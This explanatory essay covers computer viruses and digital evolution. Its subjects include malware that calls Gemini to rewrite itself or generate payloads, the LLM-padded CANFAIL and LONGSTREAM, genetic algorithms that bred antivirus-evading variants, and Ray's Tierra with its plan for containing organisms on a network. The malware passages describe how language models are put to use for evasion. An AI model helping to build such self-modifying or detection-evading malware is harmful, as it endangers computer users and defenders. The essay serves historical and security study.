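The closest precedent among the older viruses is Apparition, which Ször and Ferrie describe as the first known virus of its kind for 32-bit Windows. It carried its own source code, added and removed junk, and recompiled itself if it found a compiler on the machine. A language model can vary code much more than Apparition did, and researchers cannot work out all its possible outputs as they could with Memorial's 96 decoders. If the code really changed every hour, a signature that took a few hours to prepare would be out of date by the time it was ready.

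Relying on a remote model also has disadvantages for the attacker. Google could cut off PROMPTFLUX's access to Gemini, whereas Dark Avenger could not have switched off MtE once other people had it. Every working copy has to contact the model, which gives defenders network traffic to look for even if the code has changed completely. A language model could also make a faulty rewrite that leaves a copy unable to run or to request a new one, whereas a conventional mutation engine produces decoders by fixed rules that its author can test.

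The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025. HONESTCUE used Gemini to generate the code for its second stage, which downloaded and ran other malware, rather than to rewrite itself. It compiled that code in memory, so a scanner that read only the disk would not find it. The prompt it sent to Gemini looked harmless out of context. Google thought one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea, and it had not seen any such experiment fundamentally change the threat.

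Other attackers used a language model only before releasing their malware. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code, written by a language model, to hide the harmful part. CANFAIL included comments explaining that certain blocks were not used, and LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. In Spafford's terms, this is armouring, an old technique that language models have made easier.

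The November 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents. The main advantage was faster, larger attacks rather than better disguise. In *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Matthews (2026) quotes John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, as saying that most attackers were still exploiting known but unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

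## Whether viruses and antivirus software evolved by natural selection

By November 1996 virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, up from the 700 or so in IBM's collection a few years earlier. Nachenberg described the contest between virus authors and antivirus companies as coevolution. Whenever antivirus software improved, virus authors found new ways to hide their viruses, and he thought the companies were partly responsible for how sophisticated viruses had become. Biologists use the same word for species, such as predators and prey, that evolve in response to each other through natural selection, but programmers made the changes to viruses and scanners.

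### Three conditions

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) applied much the same test to computer viruses in *Darwin Inside the Machines*. Whether viruses pass depends on where the variation comes from.

| Source of variation | Do later copies inherit it? | Does it affect survival? |
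|---|---|---|
| A mutation engine writes a new decoder for each copy | No, the next copy gets a different one | Yes, if a scanner misses some forms |
| An accident damages a copy | Yes, if the copy still works | Usually fatal, occasionally helpful |
| A programmer writes a new version | Yes | Yes |

Polymorphic viruses don't meet the conditions for natural selection because their offspring don't inherit their decoders. Suppose a scanner misses 10% of a virus's forms and removes all the others. The survivors give their offspring new decoders at random, so only 10% of the next generation escapes, and the figure is still 10% a hundred generations later. If nine offspring in ten kept their parent's decoder and the tenth got a random one, 91% of the next generation would escape (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

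Iliopoulos and colleagues argued instead that polymorphism fails to produce natural selection because no copy is fitter than any other. They called it "cryptic variation" because it changes how a virus looks without changing what it does, so a scanner that detects the behaviour catches every copy equally. That is true of such scanners, but many others checked appearance, and the tests with Dark Avenger's engine showed that these caught some forms and missed others. Survival therefore did depend on the variation, but the survivors could not pass on their advantage.

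Accidental damage can meet all three conditions. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a variant of the Windows virus CIH that arose from a random change to code it did not need for copying. Most scanners missed the variant. An error in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are written in the small programming language built into documents. Many of the damaged copies still ran because the virus writers had told Word to ignore errors, and a copy could reproduce as long as one copying command was intact. Its offspring inherited the damage. If that damage also hid them from a scanner, this was natural selection in the ordinary sense, although it only made the viruses harder to detect.

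Such accidents rarely help. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, only a fraction of a percent of mutations leave a program working on an ordinary PC processor, compared with several percent to tens of percent in the languages that artificial life researchers designed. Nachenberg pointed out that biological viruses are so numerous that they can survive the loss of most of their mutants. A faulty computer virus would probably crash its host program and alert the user.

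### What did the selecting

Antivirus scanners selected among viruses by removing some and missing others. *Taking the redpill* (2011), a study of artificial evolution in the native code of PC processors, compares the scanners' effect to the constant pressure that immune systems and antibiotics put on parasites. The study's own experiment had almost no natural selection.

Changes in computers also affected which viruses survived. In a talk, *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, Nachenberg named new computing platforms and antivirus technology as the two main sources of new kinds of virus. IBM's records had shown the effect of a platform change when Stoned declined along with the 5.25-inch disks it needed, though nobody had changed disk sizes to get rid of the virus.

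Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, looked at 25 years of malicious software and added competition between malicious programs to the list. Smith compared this history to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another after a disturbance such as a fire. This is a weaker claim than saying that malware evolved by natural selection, because grasses can give way to trees without either evolving.

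Antivirus software meets the three conditions less well than viruses do. Scanners do not copy themselves, and their makers revised them after studying new viruses. Customers may have favoured the products that worked best, but that is selection only in the sense that applies to any product.

### Spafford's denial and his argument from size

Spafford did not count polymorphism as evolution, and he added that even the pattern by which a polymorphic virus altered itself was a human product. He anticipated the objection that outside causes, such as background radiation, also change living things. He answered that programmers were the only source of change in viruses, whereas organisms also change without any obvious outside agency. The corrupted variants of CIH and the Word viruses were later exceptions to his claim about viruses. A more important difference is that radiation has no aim, while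 a programmer can study a scanner and alter a virus specifically to get past it.

Spafford also thought that a virus able to evolve by itself would be too large to spread, and probably larger than the operating system. If he was right about its size, it would have been impractical to spread by floppy disk. For example, a virus a thousand times the size of a 50-kilobyte program would take up 50 megabytes, or about 35 floppy disks.

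But Ray's very short programs evolved without separate machinery for evolving, because copying errors and selection were enough. On an ordinary PC, the main obstacle is that code breaks easily when it changes. Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that a virus might avoid this by borrowing working code already on the computer instead of changing its own instructions at random. Their argument was theoretical, and the only attempts they knew of had failed.

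They also thought that such a virus could evolve quickly. In one long experiment, a strain of bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they expected viruses to get through a similar number in weeks. To do so in three weeks, a virus would need a new generation about every minute, which it might manage by copying itself from file to file on one machine. If it spread between machines instead, and each infected machine took five days to infect another, as in the earlier example of an epidemic, 31,500 generations would take about 430 years.

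### Ludwig's attempt

Mark Ludwig, a physicist who had left academic research, tried to add inheritance to polymorphic viruses, which lacked it. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995), a Wired article, describes the experiments that Ludwig published in his 1993 book, *Computer Viruses, Artificial Life, and Evolution*. Copies that a scanner missed could pass on the form that had let them escape detection, so scanners shaped later generations. According to Dibbell, the results showed that these viruses could "run rings around existing scanners".

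This met all three conditions without a programmer stepping in between generations. It also weakens Spafford's argument from size, because Ludwig's method worked with ordinary DOS viruses. But it doesn't refute Spafford's denial, because he had asked for a change in function, and it was again the disguise that evolved, within a range of forms that Ludwig had made possible.

Ludwig thought computer viruses were a fairer test of evolution than other artificial life, because the designers of DOS had never intended it to support digital organisms. From his experiments and calculations, he concluded that Darwin's mechanisms alone could not have produced life as we know it.

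The biologist Gert Korthof reviewed the book in *Reactive or creative evolution?*, on the website Was Darwin Wrong? He accepted that Ludwig had shown that computer viruses can evolve but rejected his conclusions about biology. Ludwig had distinguished "reactive" evolution, a response to pressure from the environment, from "creative" evolution, which he did not think natural selection could achieve. Korthof replied that reacting to an environment can produce new designs, and gave wings as an example. Birds, bats and insects are all subject to the same laws of aerodynamics, yet their wings are quite different, because selection worked on different ancestors and different variations.

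Korthof also questioned whether DOS was a neutral test. Although DOS wasn't designed for viruses, virus writers designed their programs for it with full knowledge of how it worked.

Ludwig defended the book in *Mark Ludwig* (2006). He wrote that it had shown that digital life could evolve if it was complex enough, and that he had never set out to debunk evolution. Korthof published the reply with his own comments and answered it with quotations from the book, including one that said evolutionary biology was in "an abysmal state". The experiments seem to be sound evidence that scanners can select among inherited disguises. They are poor evidence about biology, because a failure to evolve on DOS could come from the fragility of PC code, which living things do not share.

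### Evolving malware in the laboratory

Later researchers used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a population of candidate solutions and keep those that score best. In *Evolvable Malware*, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) applied one to Bagle, a worm that spread by email. They represented each version as a set of features, such as the email's subject line, and started with random combinations. The algorithm produced both known and previously unknown variants of Bagle. The known variants are the more useful result, because they show that the search could reach versions that people had released.

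In a second 2009 paper, Noreen and colleagues evolved programs meant to infect a simple type of DOS file. A significant proportion were valid viruses, and about 7% of the evolved programs evaded commercial antivirus software. In *An Evolutionary based Generative Adversarial Network Inspired Approach to Defeating Metamorphic Malware* (2023), Babaagba and Wylie evolved variants of Dougalek, a malware family that steals personal information. On average, these variants evaded 63% of antivirus products. This figure is not comparable with the 7%, which is a share of programs rather than products.

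This work shows that variation and selection can find disguises, and sometimes working viruses, that no programmer wrote line by line. It does not show that viruses evolve by natural selection, because the researchers chose what counted as success and the algorithm bred the candidates, as in the simulations that failed Ray's definition of life. *Similarities and Dissimilarities of Computer Viruses and Biological Viruses* (Korthof, 2006) reproduces a comparison with nature, where an observer can measure fitness only afterwards, from which organisms survived and reproduced. Ludwig's viruses made their own copies instead of relying on an algorithm to breed them.

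### Family trees

If new viruses descend from old ones, researchers should be able to reconstruct their family tree. Farmer and Belin wrote in 1990 that the structure of viruses naturally placed them in such a tree, with well-defined lineages. Researchers were working on methods for reconstructing it by 1996. *Malware Lineage in the Wild* (2017) cites a paper from that year called "Constructing computer virus phylogenies".

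Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) built much larger trees in *MalTree*, using 103,883 samples of malicious software from 538 families. They ran each sample in a virtual machine, so that encrypted code decoded itself, then described its structure, behaviour and byte patterns as a long list of numbers. They used the distance between two lists to measure how far the samples had diverged. One of their two methods joins the two closest samples under a supposed ancestor, then does the same with the next closest pair or group until all the samples are in one tree. For example, if A and B are 2 units apart and C is 6 units from both, the method joins A to B first and puts C on an older branch. The other method allows some lineages to change faster than others.

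A computer will produce a tree from any set of distances, whether or not the samples are related, so Amalan and colleagues checked their tree against dates. If two samples share an immediate ancestor, the one closer to that ancestor should be older. They compared this predicted order with when someone first submitted each sample to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. The predicted order matched the submission dates 87% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. The dates are only approximate, because someone may submit a program long after its author released it. Still, they are better evidence than the neat grouping of samples into families, because the system had learned from antivirus companies' family labels.

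Some families changed more than ten times as fast as others, so a detection method might go out of date much sooner for one family than for another.

A family tree is evidence of inheritance, but it doesn't show who made the changes or why some versions survived. Scholars draw similar trees for medieval manuscripts, which monks copied by hand. Farmer and Belin saw no contradiction in describing lineages of viruses while also writing that viruses "do not evolve naturally".

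### Authors and code as one evolving system

Farmer and Belin thought that viruses evolved mainly "through the intermediary" of programmers, as part of a wider theory of cultural evolution. The naturalist Lamarck wrongly believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have offspring with longer necks. But people do pass on what they have learned, so culture can change much faster than genes. Farmer and Belin extended this idea to technology, where cars "evolve" as people alter their blueprints, and to one species redesigning another. On this view, viruses and their programmers together form the evolving system, so it does not matter that viruses cannot improve by themselves.

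Dibbell gives an example of such a system, in which the Jerusalem virus gained a descendant because it had spread widely enough to reach someone who wanted to modify it. In late 1990 the virus, which had already spread from Italy to Israel and North America, infected the computer of a New York student who called himself Hellraiser. He studied it for weeks, replaced a few characters with his own tag and released the result, which antivirus researchers named Skism-1. He then founded an electronic magazine that taught others to write viruses.

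The simple account is that some people write viruses and others write scanners. Treating authors and code as one system is useful only if it predicts something that account doesn't, and it seems to make at least three such predictions.

One prediction is that viruses that spread widely should leave more variants than equally well-written viruses that do not, because more potential virus writers come across them. Jerusalem fits this prediction. The 1260 virus fits it less well, since Washburn based it on published code, and publication can bring a virus to writers' attention even if it hardly spreads. Combining the trees that Amalan and colleagues built with counts of infections could help to test the prediction.

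In the combined system, harmless viruses should also make up a larger share of the viruses in circulation than of the viruses people write, because a virus that destroys data reveals its presence. Dibbell reports that most viruses in circulation were designed to do no damage, but that could reflect their authors' preferences. Hellraiser, for example, gave up destructive payloads because he thought they gave virus writing a bad name. A proper test would compare the viruses in circulation with all the viruses people wrote, including those that never spread.

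Finally, useful features should move between unrelated viruses, because authors can borrow from any code they have seen. Dark Avenger's engine spread this way when other writers attached it to their own viruses. The history of viruses should therefore look less like a tree than that of animals, and a method that gives every sample a single line of ancestors will miss part of that history.

Under both accounts, if people stopped writing viruses, existing ones would keep spreading wherever conditions suited them. Apart from an occasional lucky accident, they would stop improving, and scanners would have time to catch up.

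## How self-copying code was made to evolve in Tierra

Random changes usually break programs on ordinary computers, so viruses improved mainly because people rewrote them. In late 1989 Thomas Ray began designing Tierra, a simulated computer on which random changes would break programs less often. He wanted to see whether programs would evolve there without anyone rewriting them.

### Why ordinary machine code breaks

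Machine code is a list of elementary instructions for a processor. Many instructions contain a number, such as an amount to add or the position of another instruction to jump to. Ray thought these numbers were part of the problem, because they allow a random change to produce many more different instructions. Some versions of the Core War language seem to have only ten instructions, but he counted about 10¹¹ when he included the numbers. Ray made the same point in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* about processors with 32-bit instructions, which have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible instructions, compared with only 64 "words" in the genetic code.

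Referring to instructions by their exact position causes another problem. If a program gains an instruction near its beginning, everything after it shifts by one place, so a jump to position 1,000 lands one instruction too early.

Some ordinary software is less fragile than this suggests. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) describes experiments on 22 programs, 14 of them production software, in which more than 30% of random changes made no difference to their test results. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the figure for PC programs at a fraction of a percent. Size may explain part of the gap, since a virus of a few hundred bytes has less spare code than a large program. Biologists think that harmless mutations help species to evolve, so the higher figure is encouraging for anyone hoping to evolve software, although harmless changes do not by themselves improve a program.

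### A more forgiving language

Ray's language, Tierran, has 32 instructions, each five bits long. Five bits have exactly 32 combinations, so flipping any bit of an instruction gives another valid instruction. The instructions contain no numbers, so a program that needs 5 has to start from zero, flip the last bit (giving 1), shift left twice (giving binary 100, or 4) and flip the last bit again (giving 101, or 5).

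A Tierran program also jumps to a pattern instead of an exact position. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing except serve as marks, 0 and 1. If the marks 0001 follow a jump, the computer searches in both directions for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and continues from there. The jump still works if the code in between gets longer or shorter. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which drift until their matching surfaces meet.

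He also protected programs from one another. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* reports that in Steen Rasmussen's earlier simulations, programs overwrote their neighbours while trying to copy themselves, and populations died very quickly. In Tierra, a program can write only to its own blocks of memory, but it can read and run the code in other programs' blocks.

### One cycle of copying and removal

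Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, himself. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are marks. It finds the patterns at its beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its size. It then requests a free block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and divides. The copy then runs as a separate program with its own simulated processor. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one, because it measures itself only once.

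The simulated processors took turns. If all turns were equally long, short programs had an advantage because they finished a copy sooner. Ray could remove this advantage by making turns proportional to program length, or favour large programs by making their turns longer still. Apart from this setting, a program's success depended on how quickly and reliably it got itself copied, and nobody scored the programs.

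Tierra introduced random changes in three ways. It flipped a bit somewhere in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flipped a bit in about one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, so between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies contained an error. Instructions also occasionally gave the wrong result, so that one meant to add 1 might add 0 or 2.

The memory held 60,000 instructions. The ancestor and its descendants filled 80% of it after executing about 400,000 instructions, and a routine called the reaper then began removing programs. The reaper removed the program at the top of a queue, and new programs joined at the bottom. Errors moved a program up the queue, while success at certain difficult instructions could move it down. Even a good program became more likely to be removed as it aged.

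### The first run

Steven Levy (1992) reports in *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation* that researchers at Los Alamos, where Ray had gone for advice, expected the project to take years. They told him that his instructions were too brittle and that mutations would stop the system. Ray wrote the ancestor just to test the simulator, but he said he "never had to write another creature." He started it on his laptop on the night of 3 January 1990.

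At first almost every program was an exact copy of the ancestor. Then a strain with 79 instructions appeared and overtook the ancestor, and shorter strains followed. A program with only 45 instructions appeared next. It was too short to copy itself but soon became as common as the leading strain.

Ray traced this program to a change in a single bit. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. If the third digit of the first pattern flips, the two patterns match, and the program measures itself only up to the start of its copying routine. It calculates its size as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring have no copying routine, but they can find one in a neighbouring program, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, and run it there. Ray called them parasites. A parasite does not damage its host, the program whose copying routine it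 uses, but competes with it for memory and processor time.

Parasites were therefore to be expected. At Ray's usual error rate, that bit should flip about once in every 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy took just over 800 instructions, so the flip should happen once in roughly 4 to 10 million instructions, or within an hour on his laptop. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million instructions, and other mutations may have produced some of them.

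Parasites could not replace their hosts completely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, and their failed searches moved them up the reaper's queue. As the parasites died off, the hosts recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Some hosts with 79 instructions then proved resistant. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little but soon disappeared, though it survived indefinitely with the ancestor. Later a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. It differed from the original parasite in one place, where seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one. Ray tried 14 other 51-instruction parasites against the resistant hosts, and all failed. Levy explains that the resistant hosts no longer kept a record of their position and size, and that a parasite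 running their code lost its own record too. The new parasites could measure themselves again.

In other runs, Ray found that an 80-instruction program had evolved to exploit parasites. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the program replaced the parasite's record of its position and size with its own, so the parasite's processor copied the program from then on. Such programs drove parasites to extinction. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only next to similar ones, and later 27-instruction cheats that placed themselves between two neighbours and took over their processors.

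Parasites also kept other programs from dying out. Ray put 20 kinds of host together with mutation switched off, and only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one kind of parasite, 16 kinds, including the parasite, were left after 35 million.

Selection improved the copying routine as well. In a few hours, programs evolved that copied themselves 5.75 times as efficiently as the ancestor. Some used a trick that programmers call loop unrolling, in which a program does several rounds of work before checking whether it has finished.

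Ray had chosen the language, the ancestor and the rules for sharing processor time, but he had not written a parasite or a defence against one. Tierra therefore showed that code can evolve new behaviour that no programmer wrote, whereas scanners had only selected for new disguises among viruses.

### Where the novelty stopped

In the longest of Ray's early runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, programs stayed around 80 instructions long for at least 178 million executed instructions. Then, within another 1 or 2 million, programs 400 to 800 instructions long took over. He never saw these communities evolve substantially larger programs, and two of them died out, probably because longer programs accumulated too many copying errors.

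Longer programs were not necessarily more complex. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured complexity by how much of a program matters to its behaviour. If n programs of length L behave alike, the complexity is

C = L − log₃₂ n

For example, if 32²⁰ different programs of 80 instructions all behave the same way, 20 instructions' worth of the code makes no difference, and the complexity is 60. Standish applied this measure to a run of 6 billion instructions. Program lengths grew from 80 to 526, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70, while a later 397-instruction program scored only about 34. The result depends on what counts as behaviour, which Standish defined by how programs affected each other in pairs. He also allowed that complexity might take longer to build up. But the result is good evidence that most of the extra length was padding.

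*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) distinguishes systems in which adaptive evolution is absent, bounded or unbounded. Ray considered open-ended evolution a requirement for life and described Tierra as having it, but Tierra's evolution seems to have been bounded. Other artificial systems did no better. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* concludes from 60 years of such research that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough to keep producing surprising organisms. So computer viruses would not necessarily have kept improving even if they had met all three conditions.

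Ray largely accepted the criticism. He wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis" and that individual programs generally did not become more complex, though the community arguably did. He did not think more memory alone would help. He believed that large increases in complexity needed a richer community of competing organisms, and hoped that a version spread over a network would provide more varied conditions. He also admitted that nobody yet knew the potential of digital evolution, because the programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information.

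In Avida, a system that Tierra inspired in 1993, the designers instead set programs a series of tasks and rewarded them with extra processor time for doing arithmetic. Complexity increased, as Standish acknowledged, but partly because people kept supplying new problems.

### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both began with a self-copying program written by a person. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and split it again. Programs could rewrite themselves and their partners, and nobody scored the programs.

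Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They were rarely present at the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

Some of the same researchers later revised this conclusion. The 2024 experiments had detected self-copying programs only when they took over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that could recognise a single self-copying program, and counted how many programs they had to test before finding one.

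| How the programs arose | Average number tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Random programs modified themselves and each other in pairs | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, with bytes as common as in the paired system shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| New random programs, half of whose bytes were instructions | 450,000 |
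| Existing programs with 1% of bytes changed each round, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| The same, but with half the new bytes instructions | 4.1 million |

Random change can therefore produce a self-copying program at least as fast as pairing can, but only with a suitable mixture of bytes. The paired system developed a fairly good mixture by itself, whereas the researchers chose the best mixtures for random change. A self-copying program still needed pairing to take over, because it can copy itself over another program only when the two meet.

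Whether self-copying programs arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found none after billions of executions in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although such programs spread quickly if someone added one. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance. But self-copying programs did arise in the instruction sets of two real processors, the Z80 and the Intel 8080, which suggests that a language doesn't have to be specially designed to support evolution.

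Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, tracked how self-copying evolved in 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. The earliest successful copiers used a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. Later ones used a single instruction that copies a whole block, which took only a few bytes and survived mutations better. Programs that could evaluate a given polynomial got more chances to interact, which sped up the shift to block copying because compact copiers had room for the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the block-copying instruction, the programs evolved a copying loop instead.

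The simulation was still more forgiving than a working computer. An address outside the memory wrapped round to a valid position, and every program stopped after a fixed number of instructions, so bad addresses and endless loops couldn't crash the system. Progress also depended on how the researchers arranged the tasks. Populations that worked on one polynomial in isolation solved at most the 15 simplest of 32, even with 32 times as many programs per task. Separate populations that occasionally exchanged programs solved many more. Cicala and colleagues acknowledged that complexity was capped, partly by the 32-byte limit.

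### A language model in place of random mutation

An experimenter can use better mutations instead of a more forgiving programming language. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrite Core War programs. A separate algorithm ran the new versions against opponents and kept the best program of each type.

Programs that the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written programs. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each of the 294 through 1,000 rewrites. Together the specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written programs, but a typical specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%. In a second experiment, each new program had to do well against all its predecessors. The programs became better against opponents they had never met, and separate runs gradually converged on similar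 behaviour, although their code remained just as varied.

This shows that a language model, like human virus writers, can make useful changes to code in which random mutations mostly fail, but not that such code evolves unaided. Some Core War programs copy themselves during a battle, but here the algorithm selected which programs to keep and the model wrote their successors. To evolve like Ray's programs, they would have to pass on changes by copying themselves.

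## Keeping evolving code contained: the plan to spread Tierra over the internet

Ray first planned to evolve his programs in the ordinary machine code of a personal computer. According to Levy, the computer would have stood alone with a label reading "containment facility" and metal bars over its disk drive and serial port, so that nobody could insert a disk or plug in a cable. But someone careless or malicious could still have moved a program to another machine. If it got onto one of the University of Delaware's shared mainframes, it might have infected other people's work or reached the internet.

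The Morris worm had spread across the internet only a year earlier, but all its copies ran the same instructions. Ray's programs would have kept changing, and those that people found hardest to remove would have left the most descendants. Levy compares them to insects that become immune to DDT.

When Ray visited Los Alamos in October 1989, Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that it would be safer to simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one and write his programs in a language that worked only there. Ray followed this advice when he built Tierra.

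The group worried about escape, and most of them also doubted that such brittle code could evolve. Only Steen Rasmussen had full faith in the plan, according to Ray's *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993). Grow by Ginkgo (2021) quotes Stephanie Forrest, who was there, as saying she "thought it was hopeless". An invented language helped with both problems because Ray could make it forgiving and it would be useless anywhere else.

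*The Virtual Computer* (Ray, 1995) gives the danger of ever-changing viruses and worms as the most urgent reason for not evolving real machine code. Ray adds that the programs would have become obsolete along with the processor they ran on, whereas a simulated computer could move to new hardware. He also admits that both reasons might not matter if real machine code was too brittle to evolve. The later experiments with Z80 code suggest that his caution was reasonable, because self-copying programs did evolve in it, though only in a forgiving simulation.

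### What the virtual-computer argument says

Bytes do nothing until a processor executes them as instructions, and different kinds of processor interpret the same bytes differently. Nobody has built a processor that executes Tierran instructions, so a Tierran program can run only on the Tierra simulator. On any other computer, it is only data and can't copy itself. Ray compared it to a Macintosh program on an IBM PC, or to the figures in a spreadsheet.

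Hayles illustrates this in *Narratives of Artificial Life* with the patterns that Tierran programs use to find their place. An ordinary computer has no instruction to search for a matching pattern, so it would treat 0110 as data. A processor forced to execute the bytes would decode them as quite different instructions, and they would be about as likely to copy themselves as the bytes of a photograph.

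A program running inside Tierra needs a second barrier, because the simulator that carries out its instructions runs on a real processor and can use the real memory and disk. When a Tierran program writes to a memory location, for example, the simulator changes an entry in the block of memory it has set aside for Tierra. Tierran has no instruction for opening a file or using the rest of the computer's memory, so a program written in it cannot make the simulator do either.

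Simulation alone provides only the second barrier. A virus running in an antivirus scanner's virtual computer is harmless while it stays there, but the same bytes would work on an ordinary PC because the virtual computer imitates a real processor. Tierran programs would not work on a PC, because they are written in a machine language that no real computer uses.

The argument shows only where the programs can run. It does not cover how much processor time or network capacity the simulator uses, or what people might do with a program after taking it out of the simulator.

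### A reserve on volunteers' computers

In 1993 Ray took leave from Delaware to work at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, where he tried to get past the point at which Tierra stopped producing anything new. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) blames the simplicity of Tierra's environment. A program of 20 to 60 bytes that only copied itself quickly would beat a much more complex one, which took longer to copy. Ray wanted an environment in which copying quickly was not enough to win.

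Ray estimated that a single computer able to provide such surroundings would cost $300 million, according to Slack's *Virtual Evolution*. The internet already connected many machines that sat idle for part of the day. He presented his plan to use them at an artificial life conference in the summer of 1994, alongside a plan to protect rainforest in Costa Rica.

Volunteers would install the Tierra simulator, which would use only their computers' spare processor time. New instructions would let an organism (Ray's word for a self-copying program) gather information about other machines in the reserve and send its code to one of them. The simulator on the first machine would pass the code to the simulator on the second, which would run it in its own block of memory.

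Spare processor time would vary by place and hour. There would usually be more at night, so Ray imagined organisms migrating around the planet to stay on the dark side. But if they all went to the same idle machine, none would get much time there, so they would also have to respond to one another. He hoped these demands would set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution more than 500 million years ago that produced many kinds of complex animal.

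Under the proposal, organisms would never use the real internet directly, because the simulator would handle all communication between machines, and the simulator would not evolve. Ray compared it to a mail program. He argued that although nobody controls the people who write emails, and some are malicious, their messages do no harm on the network because they are just data. He also planned to strictly limit how much each organism could send, so that a mutant could not flood the network. If traffic was still too heavy, he could charge organisms for access so that they would evolve to use less of it. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

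The comparison to email was unfortunate, because messages are harmless only if the program that receives them treats them as data. The Morris worm had entered many machines by getting their mail program to run commands instead of just delivering a message.

### Harvesting evolved programs

Ray also hoped the reserve would produce useful software, and ATR funded him partly because the organisms might be marketable. He thought people should let evolution produce new organisms and then look for uses for them, rather than breed programs for a purpose chosen in advance. Nobody would have thought of making silk from a silk moth, he argued, without having seen one first.

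"Digital naturalists" would study life in the reserve and capture promising organisms. Developers would then breed them, perhaps adding some handwritten code, and neuter them so they could no longer reproduce. Customers would run them without mutation. To make them faster, developers might translate them from Tierran into code that ran directly on customers' machines. The organisms in the reserve would belong to the public, but companies could sell the ones they domesticated.

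Ray thought evolved software would be unsuitable for accounting or other precise calculation. It would do better at tasks such as pattern recognition, where a customer could judge the results without understanding the code. He compared this to raising a guard dog. The owner cannot check the puppy's neural circuitry but can see whether it learns to bark at strangers.

### The fear of escape and other objections

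The most common fear was that the organisms would escape and run wild on the internet. Slack (1994) announced the plan to Wired readers in *Revolution in A-Life Evolution* and explained that the virtual network was there so that the organisms could not "escape and devour the computers they occupy".

Ray answered such fears in his *Network Tierra FAQ*. The simulator did not copy itself, mutate or move between machines, so it would run only where someone had downloaded and installed it. This also met Spafford's objection that viruses run without consent. Organisms could use only the block of memory that the simulator provided, and could not use the disk.

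The simulator also controlled where organisms could go. An organism might evolve to produce any number as the address of its next machine, including that of a computer outside the reserve. Before sending the organism, the simulator replaced the number with the closest matching address of a participating machine, so the organism would stay within the reserve.

At a 1995 workshop on the project, participants unanimously agreed that escape was not a realistic danger. Their verdict is not very independent evidence, because Ray drafted the report himself and revised it after comments from eight others, several of whom had worked on Tierra or the similar system Avida.

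Shimomura, who knew Tierra only in outline, was more concerned about people misusing the reserve. Its thousands of linked simulators would amount to one of the largest computers in the world, and someone might release an organism that spread through it while secretly doing a large calculation, such as breaking a code. Ray compared such an organism to bananas planted in a rainforest, which die. He argued that the calculation would slow the organism down, so selection would eliminate either the organism or the calculation.

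Not everyone accepted this, because a talented programmer might design an organism that could bear the extra work for long enough. Ray pointed out that it would be easier to set up fake machines that kept flooding the reserve with new copies. Everyone agreed that flooding could work and suggested tools to detect it.

The plan also put volunteers' privacy at risk. Organisms could measure how fast Tierra was running on each machine, which would show when the owner was probably at the keyboard. The participants thought the documentation should warn volunteers about both risks, which could arise even if no organism escaped and the simulator worked exactly as Ray had designed it.

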